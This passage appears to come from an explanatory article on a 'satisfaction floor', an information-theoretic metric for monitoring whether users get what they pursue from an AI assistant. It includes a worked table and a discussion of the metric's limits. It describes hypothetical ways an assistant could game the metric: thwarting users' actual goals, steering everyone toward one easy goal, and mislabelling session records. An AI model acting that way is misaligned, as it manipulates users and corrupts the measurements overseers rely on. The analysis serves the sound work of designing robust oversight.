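$$\mathrm{Rev}\;\ge\;p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q},\qquad q=\frac{K}{N}$$

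Here p is the share of sessions in which people get what they were pursuing. N is the number of goals on the list, and K is the average number that come true in a session, whether or not the person wanted them. The ratio q = K/N is the chance that a goal picked at random comes true. The floor is high when p and q are far apart. Unlike the floor based on individual power, it also works when one outcome can satisfy several goals.

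With eight goals, it gives the following results:

| What happens in the sessions | p | K | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People usually get what they pursue | 90% | 2 | 1.37 bits |
| They get it less often | 60% | 2 | 0.40 bits |
| They do no better than chance | 25% | 2 | 0 bits |
| They never get it | 0% | 2 | 0.42 bits |
| They always get it and nothing else | 100% | 1 | 3 bits |
| They get everything except what they pursue | 0% | 7 | 3 bits |

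A fall from 1.37 to 0.40 bits would be a useful warning that people were losing the ability to get what they want from the system. But anyone monitoring the floor also has to check whether p is above or below q, because the last two rows have the same score even though people always succeed in one and always fail in the other.

An assistant trained to maximise the floor could therefore work out what people want and bring about every goal except that one. Requiring p to exceed q would prevent this, but the assistant could still persuade everyone to pursue the same easy goal. If they all attained it and no other goal came true, the floor would be 3 bits, but the true goal revelation would be zero because an observer would already know what everyone was pursuing. The theorem assumes that all goals are equally likely, which would no longer be true once the assistant had persuaded everyone to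 pursue the same one.

The records can also be manipulated. Somebody has to note what each person was pursuing and whether they got it, and if the assistant did this itself, it could record whatever happened as what the person had wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the floor depends on the quality of these labels, on the list of goals, and on where one session ends and the next begins. They argue that rewarding a system based on its own measurements would corrupt those measurements, so they recommend using the floor for monitoring and not for training.

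Keeping the floor out of training removes most, but not all, of this pressure. A company that tests twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest floor is also optimising the floor, although much less thoroughly than training would. The company would have to check the chosen version another way, such as by asking people whether they got what they wanted.
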